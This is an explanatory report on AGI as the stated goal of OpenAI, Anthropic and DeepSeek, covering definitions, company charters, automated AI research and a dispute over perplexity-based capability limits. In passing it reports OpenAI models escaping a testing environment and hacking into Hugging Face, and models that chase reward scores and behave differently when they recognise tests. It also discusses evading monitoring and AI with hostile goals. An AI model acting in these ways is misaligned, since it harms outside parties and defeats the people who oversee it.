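# Artificial general intelligence as the stated goal of US AI developers and their Chinese rivals

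## What artificial general intelligence means and how it became a company goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one kind of job, such as playing chess. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, and each company pursuing it defines it differently. Some of the world's richest technology companies name AGI, or something close to it, as their goal. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese example.

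The goal of building artificial general intelligence is older than the term. The researchers who founded AI as a field, at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, wanted machines that could simulate every feature of human intelligence, and many of them expected to succeed within a generation. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, programs for particular tasks such as chess or forecasting improved a great deal over the following decades, but progress towards human-like intelligence proved elusive. By the early 2000s most of the field worked on narrow problems, and a researcher who talked openly about building a general mind risked looking foolish.

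### From a paper on war to a research community

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future wars by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, a still speculative way of building things molecule by molecule with machines that copy themselves. He worried that such machines, AI, or both together would upset the balance between armed states.

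On AI, Gubrud argued that people, not materials, limit how many weapons a country can make. Workers get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A machine that could replace the human brain in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle would remove that limit. Two rivals with such machines would each have reason to start building weapons first, and perhaps to strike first. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that equal or surpass the brain "in complexity and speed", can learn and reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence at nearly any stage of industrial or military work. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He also expected that they could work as engineers on their own improvement. He proposed arms control and, eventually, a shared international security system. The first known use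 of the term AGI therefore already linked it to an arms race between states.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, popularised the phrase without knowing it had been used before. According to his account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title around 2002 for a book they were editing on ways to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. "Real AI" seemed too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for a similar idea, but that term implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel did not love Legg's phrase either, because no real system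 will ever be totally general. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates his popularising of the term to 2007.

Goertzel set out to build a movement around AGI. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he describes a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008, which then became annual. At the workshop he learned that many AI researchers had ambitions for general AI but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. He says one of his main motives was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He also kept the conferences neutral about method, because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the problem to one favoured technique. AGI thus came to name a goal without specifying a method, which probably made the term easier for later companies with quite different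 methods to adopt.

### The companies that took up the goal

Legg completed a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and brought the idea of AGI into business in 2010, when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google later bought the company, now called Google DeepMind, where Legg is chief AGI scientist.

OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The announcement does not use the term AGI. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote it, referred to "human-level AI", which they thought could do great good or great damage, and whose arrival they called hard to predict. They wanted a leading institution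 in place that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, reported that OpenAI hoped to see AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version of the announcement that OpenAI now hosts says "as possible". OpenAI was formally using the term AGI by 2018, the year of its charter.

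Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, at least nine colleagues joined them. When it announced its first funding in May 2021, Anthropic (2021) said it wanted to make research advances towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them in ways that benefit people. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it was founded because its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well.

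DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists it in its overview *AGI* with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI among the developers that have stated an intention to build AGI. In little more than fifteen years, companies had come to advertise an aim that researchers once hid from their colleagues.

### Four kinds of definition

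People who talk about AGI usually rely on one of four kinds of definition, and the same machine can qualify as AGI under one but not another.

Some definitions of AGI are based on the economic work a machine can do. The best known is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The labour market provides a list of tasks and a price for each, which makes this definition somewhat concrete. But the definition includes physical work, so whether a machine that does only desk work could qualify depends on how one adds up the value of cooking, building and nursing. METR counts only non-physical work, but requires AGI to automate the vast majority of it at an expert's level, including projects that last for months.

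Google DeepMind compares mental abilities instead. Its 2025 definition, which Fletcher and Khan (2026) quote in *Pathways to AGI*, is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan, of Salford Business School, object that the wording doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average of everybody. These are very different thresholds. A machine could match the typical adult at law, chemistry and programming while knowing very little about any of them. Fletcher and Khan add that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any individual for at least a decade, yet nobody calls it AGI, so breadth has to count as well as skill.

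A third tradition focuses on the ability to learn new things. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills. On that view, an AGI is a machine that can master an unfamiliar task with little preparation. As Fletcher and Khan summarise his reasoning, a developer can get a high score on almost any task by supplying enough relevant data, so the score is weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new. Pei Wang, who edited the journal of Goertzel's research community, likewise defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In 2007, Legg and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, which does not mention people. Legg later co-authored the Google DeepMind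 post that uses people as the yardstick.

The last kind of definition is based on AI's effects on society rather than its abilities. AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution is usually called transformative AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed economic growth of 10% a year as the sign of true AGI, and Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly once agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a workplace test, which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and the employer decides whether to hire it. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Effects on society are hard to fake, but they also depend on regulation and on how quickly firms adopt a tool, so a very capable system could exist for some time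 before it met any of these definitions.

Definitions of AGI would disagree about a model that does nearly all office work better than the typical office worker, but only the kinds of work its developers prepared it for, and that most firms have yet to adopt. Google DeepMind's definition would probably cover it. OpenAI's might, depending on how much economically valuable work is physical. Chollet's would exclude it, as would a definition based on effects. Daniela Amodei has already speculated that some current models are a kind of AGI because Claude codes as well as Anthropic's top engineers, though that is evidence about only one valuable skill. People also dispute whether any test could settle such claims.

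### Training, compute and the frontier

Companies, rather than universities, ended up pursuing AGI largely because of how developers make modern AI models. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, or weights. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of text while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to make it better at predicting what comes next. Further training reinforces useful answers and successful solutions. The weights then mostly stay fixed when people run the model. Both training and running a model require compute, the computing power of large stocks of specialised chips.

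In the mid-2010s, some of the researchers who later founded Anthropic noticed that larger AI systems were consistently more capable. Anthropic recalled in 2023 that the compute used to train the largest models was then growing about tenfold a year. In 2019, several of the same researchers formulated scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves by a predictable amount when it is made larger and trained on more data. They then led the work on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that applied these findings at scale. Researchers still disagree about whether scaling is enough to reach AGI or whether the field needs a fundamentally new idea. For companies, the predictability was what mattered, because it meant they could make progress by spending more money.

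In 2015 OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of its $1 billion over the next few years. But in its 2018 charter it anticipated having to "marshal substantial resources", and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can stop being one within months as better models come out. Most leading American developers keep the weights, or trained parameters, of their frontier models private and let customers use the models over the internet. DeepSeek releases its main models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back or control who uses them.

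Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. Most accounts place it beyond AGI, though some writers merge the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the Marine Corps University's website, uses the two terms interchangeably. Because of this confusion, a claim that AGI is near sounds modest or alarming depending on which meaning the listener has in mind.

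Automated AI research, in which AI does the research that produces the next AI, might lead from AGI to superintelligence. If each generation speeds up the development of the next, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, the possibility Gubrud raised in 1997. METR notes that this speedup could begin before AGI, since a system does not have to match people at everything to help write code and run experiments. Anthropic was already describing the beginnings of it in 2023, when it said that coding models were making its researchers more productive.

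### Mission, plan and forecast

When a company says that it is "working on AGI", it may be stating a mission (an outcome it wants), a plan (what it will do to bring that outcome about) or a forecast (when AGI will come). The opening lines of OpenAI's charter contain all three. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The plan is to "attempt to directly build" it, though OpenAI will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others achieve that outcome. The forecast is that the timeline "remains uncertain".

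Anthropic's statements also divide into a mission, a plan and a forecast. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct that the company wants from its models, gives the mission as to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". *Making AI systems you can rely on*, on the company's website, describes a plan to build "frontier AI systems" and never uses the term AGI. In 2023, the company forecast that AI's largest effects might start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade".

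Both formal missions concern how AGI or transformative AI turns out, and neither requires the company to build it. Both companies are working towards it anyway, and their legal and public wording has sometimes made building it part of the mission. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it described the mission as "ensuring the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". The charter's "attempt" to build AGI became "We are building" on a later company page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement across OpenAI's nine annual tax filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. OpenAI again separated the mission from building AGI when it explained the rewording. It said it had rephrased the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and that building safe AGI was how it planned to achieve this. Anthropic's legal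 purpose explicitly includes development. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, published the wording from the company's incorporation papers. In 2021 the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement, and in later versions it was to do so for humanity's "long term benefit".

A company whose mission is a good outcome from AGI could pursue it by campaigning or advising governments, without training large models. The decision to build frontier models also assumes that AGI or something like it is coming whether or not the company takes part, and that a company can do more good at the frontier than away from it. Someone who rejects either assumption can share the mission and still oppose building the models. Anthropic defended both assumptions in 2023. It wrote that it might prefer a transition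 spread over centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated. It also wrote that the most serious safety problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, so safety researchers would need access to such systems. It allowed that its whole picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded".

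## OpenAI: general AI that benefits everyone

Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a company has to build frontier models to influence how AGI turns out, and OpenAI made the argument first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". If several companies accept that argument, they may end up racing each other without time for caution. OpenAI recognized this risk in 2018 and offered to step aside for a rival under certain conditions. By late 2026 it was proposing that every developer accept limits.

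### The charter and the promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is demanding, since it excludes systems that beat professionals only when someone directs them closely, and systems that merely match professionals. Whether a system qualified as AGI once had contractual consequences, because OpenAI's deals with Microsoft included an AGI clause. An older version of OpenAI's page about its vision for AGI described AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That wording mentions neither autonomy nor work, so a system could arguably meet it without being able to do any whole job.

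Most of the charter is about how OpenAI would behave on the way to AGI. The company promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty, a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own, was to humanity. It also said it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less as concerns about safety and security grew.

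The charter's most unusual commitment was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI made this commitment because it was worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

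The reasoning is that a company behind in a race is tempted to cut safety work to catch up, and the leader is tempted to do the same to stay ahead. If the company that is behind joins the leader, both temptations weaken. But OpenAI named no outside judge, so it would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and whether the odds of success had passed one half. Rivals could hardly plan around such a promise, so it does less to calm a race.

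### Altman's principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement under its chief executive's name (Altman, 2026). *Our principles* keeps the mission sentence, "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity", but does not define AGI. It uses the term only twice, while OpenAI's charter, which is less than half as long, uses it twelve times. Altman wrote that the goal is to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as ...". He contrasted a future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way.

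Under the charter, OpenAI could succeed if its work helped someone else build safe AGI. Its new goal of putting general AI in as many hands as possible takes products, data centres and a very large number of users, so it gives OpenAI a more direct reason to grow than the charter's mission did.

Altman grouped the company's commitments under five headings. Democratisation means resisting the consolidation of power and making key decisions about AI through democratic processes instead of leaving them to AI companies. Empowerment means giving users wide latitude. Universal prosperity means cheap and plentiful AI, possibly alongside new economic models that governments would have to consider. Resilience means working with others against new risks, such as models that make it easier to create a pathogen. Adaptability means changing position as the company learns, and Altman could imagine periods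 when OpenAI would give up some empowerment for more resilience.

Altman's text does not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start assisting it. In the closest passage, he expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This allows for a pause, which the charter did not mention, but does not commit OpenAI to anything if another company is ahead.

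It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. Altman wrote that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, but he did not mention the charter or say whether his principles replaced it. The charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months later, so the company seems not to have withdrawn the promise. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, however, OpenAI (2026) presented Altman's five principles as the guide to its work and did not mention the charter, so it does not seem to be using the promise.

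The promise dropped out of view at an awkward time. When Altman published the principles, OpenAI was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, just under two years later. The charter's example of a trigger for the promise also used a two-year span. An automated researcher would not be AGI by the charter's definition, but it might well bring AGI close.

Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a German news report, described OpenAI's principles as less about AGI and more about power and the present. That is a fair reading, but the company's research targets are longer-term.

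### From five levels to an automated researcher

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI measured its progress on an internal five-level scale. Level 1 was conversation, and level 2 was reasoning at the standard of someone with a doctorate, without assistance. Level 3 was agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Level 4 was systems that innovate, and level 5 was AI that could do the work of a whole organisation. The scale, as reported, had no level labelled AGI. The levels implied that abilities would arrive in order, but they have not done so neatly. By 2026 OpenAI's models were answering long-standing open questions in mathematics, while its agents still failed at many routine research tasks.

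OpenAI's later targets concern automated AI research. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said OpenAI could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he described these objectives as the "core thrust of our research program". OpenAI defines an intern-level system as one that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) described the researcher planned for 2028 as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

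OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met the intern target. Its main evidence was how much work its staff were handing over to agents. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas in June agents had still contributed less effort than people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents were doing more at every stage of research but still rarely did high-level planning.

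These figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, which is only indirect evidence that the agents are good. OpenAI's researchers can use computing power far more freely than a paying customer could. By October the median researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and the heaviest tenth of users at least $23,000. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives better evidence because it estimates how often agents finish a task without help. Between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

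An agent working alone still failed about two-thirds of the time on tasks that take a person most of a day. That does not contradict OpenAI's announcement, since its definition of an intern includes human direction, and a human intern also needs help. But OpenAI chose the target, the definition and the measurements, and a stricter definition would have led to a different conclusion. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is stronger evidence than the milestone.

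OpenAI argues for automating research partly on safety grounds. Its *Built for broad benefit* predicts that within a few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. It adds that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is a hard research problem, so researchers will need AI to test ideas and find mistakes. OpenAI's earlier essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly calls the division between safety and capability work a "false dichotomy", since the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

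This argument is weakest on speed, because the same agents can also work on making models more capable, and safety research may not gain as much from them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring, but that this progress is unlikely to be fast enough to match the possible acceleration in model training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI has shifted some effort in response. Its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

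Automated research could also turn into recursive self-improvement (RSI). In June, OpenAI asked for the US government's AI testing centre to prioritise monitoring progress towards RSI. It wrote in September that it does not know how to achieve full RSI safely, and in November that its reports "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". Willison (2026) nevertheless remarked that RSI looked like OpenAI's "new AGI". OpenAI's distinction between automated research and full RSI depends on people continuing to set priorities and check results. But the automated researcher it wants by 2028 would set its own research questions, so the distinction will get harder to maintain as OpenAI approaches its target.

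### Buying compute and releasing in steps

Running thousands of research agents takes a lot of compute, and so does offering general AI to everyone. Altman acknowledged that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and to push for data centres all around the world. He attributed this to a belief in universal prosperity. He argued that people will find new ways to create value if they all have easy-to-use AI with plenty of compute behind it, which requires a huge amount of infrastructure and much lower costs. The purchases fit this aim, but they would also fit a plan simply to lead the market, so it is impossible to tell from the spending alone which motive matters more.

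Under an approach called iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successively stronger systems, watches what happens and adjusts, so that society can get used to each level of capability before the next arrives. Altman traces the approach to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing because it was unsure how they would affect society. He now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". OpenAI says it will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in.

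Iterative deployment works best for harms that appear after release and that people can repair. It does little about a model that causes trouble before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training work in response. Altman wrote that, besides deploying iteratively, OpenAI had to make its systems safe and continue its alignment research.

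### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as people's own abilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing and why.

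Altman and Brockman also explained why OpenAI would not adopt such limits alone. In September the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies held themselves to similar standards. Under shared standards, developers would not fall behind for being cautious. The charter had addressed the same worry by having one company give way to another. The new proposal would let all of them keep competing within common limits, and OpenAI wrote that it did not want a race with a "sole winner".

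Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future. This statement of priorities goes further than anything in the charter, but it is incomplete as a plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

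### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of N tokens, in which p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the token that came second, and so on:

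perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each token. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4, so the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the average before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity or loss. The loss in this example is 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

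Pachocki (2026) made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman's proposal. He argued that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from pretraining, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and that later techniques mostly harness the result. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a model that can guess what comes next needs less stored information to reproduce a text. To compress a mathematical proof or a computer program very well, a model has to capture something of how it works.

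OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a more recent model. If the losses use natural logarithms, as in the formula, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the recent model about 47%.

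Pachocki linked these seemingly small steps to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 its models began to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also warned that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' chains of thought.

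Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own list of four problems with the measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also misses gains made after pretraining, and Pachocki conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will represent larger jumps in intelligence, so developers would find it harder to choose a sensible limit when they most needed one.

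The comparison problem looks solvable. Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and got a directly comparable score of 0.819. That worked because the two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text instead of per token.

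A more serious problem is that loss does not capture gains made after pretraining. The AI newsletter writer thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the progress must have come from later stages of training. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, which is a good reason to track it, but thezvi adds that a jump in mathematical ability at a loss of 0.76 does not prove that the lower loss caused it.

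### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss "an excellent research tool" and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. His main reason was that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

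Kaplan supported this with OpenAI's figures, which he compared with scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses internally to rate finished models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
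| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it becomes a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. Larsen and his colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing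 down.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score or pursue unintended goals. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, models with larger pretraining runs have tended to do better. The score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). A limit on loss could therefore steer companies towards the riskier way of making a model stronger. Kaplan cautioned, though, that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may score better partly because they behave differently under test.

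OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than this exchange might suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he had already conceded that perplexity does not measure what happens after pretraining. They differ mainly over which stage of training is likely to produce the next unexpected dangerous capability. Loss changed little from 2023 to late 2025 while models improved greatly, which supports Kaplan's view, but the steep fall in loss during 2026 and the mathematical results that accompanied it support Pachocki's.

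Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. That delay would affect OpenAI's research programme more directly than a limit on perplexity. Under a perplexity limit alone, OpenAI's agents could continue to speed up reinforcement learning, and the company could still pursue its automated researcher by March 2028.

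## Anthropic: building powerful AI in order to make it safe

Anthropic rarely uses the word AGI for its goal. Its mission refers to the world's safe passage through transformative AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". The difference is partly one of vocabulary. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the more familiar term when it titled its examination of Anthropic's forecasts for powerful AI *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. But Amodei's definition of powerful AI is much more detailed than OpenAI's definition of AGI, and Anthropic's case for building such systems starts from the danger they pose.

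### Amodei's definition of powerful AI

Amodei gave his definition in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do in the five to ten years after it reached a certain level. "I dislike the term AGI", he wrote in an aside. Producta's *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* quotes his reason, that the term is imprecise and has "gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". Amodei also disliked hearing company leaders talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought it dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms or companies as shaping the world on their own.

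By powerful AI he means a model, or several models working together, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and create difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all more skilfully than the most capable humans.
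- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design robots for its own use.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, which Amodei based on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. Each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow equipment or software may hold it back.
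- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specialising.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter because it requires a system to surpass the best humans, not just to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It is looser because, unlike OpenAI's, it leaves out physical work. It also includes speed and number of copies, which the charter does not mention, so a model that reasoned like a Nobel laureate but was too expensive to run more than a few times would not qualify.

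A system has to meet the whole list, and progress on it has been uneven. By late 2026, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is one of Amodei's examples of intelligence. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, though it still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. A system needs that kind of judgement to work alone for weeks "as a smart employee would".

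### The country of geniuses as a threat

Amodei used the same definition to describe risks in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has perhaps 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and the adviser has to decide what to worry about.

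Amodei lists five worries. The country might have hostile goals. It might follow instructions from anyone, including terrorists. A dictator or a rogue company might control it and use it to dominate the world. Even if it were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth. And it might destabilise the world by changing it so fast. He thinks a competent adviser would probably call the country the most serious threat to national security in a century.

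The speeds he gives in this passage are inconsistent. In his definition the copies work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, in the thought experiment they work hundreds of times faster, and he then assumes that the country can take only ten cognitive actions for each human one. Ten to one is enough for his argument, because a state that needs a month to respond would face the equivalent of ten months' work.

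Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. For the essay, he assumed a "decent chance" of that timing and a very strong chance of powerful AI within the next few years. He thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively and carefully.

That optimism matters to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei rejects both the view that AI could not possibly turn on people and the view that it inevitably will. Anthropic's reasoning works only if the risk is serious, since otherwise the world would not need such a company. It also requires that a careful developer can reduce the risk, since nobody could justify building a technology certain to cause catastrophe.

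Anthropic justifies building a technology it fears by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, that safety research needs frontier models, and that a careful leader can make its rivals compete on safety.

### The claim that the technology is coming anyway

Amodei calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "inevitable". His main evidence is the scaling laws. He says AI's cognitive abilities have risen smoothly for about a decade, despite repeated public claims that it was hitting a wall. Three years before his essay, models struggled with primary school arithmetic, and by January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over nearly all their coding to AI. He expected AI to speed up this progress by helping to build its successors.

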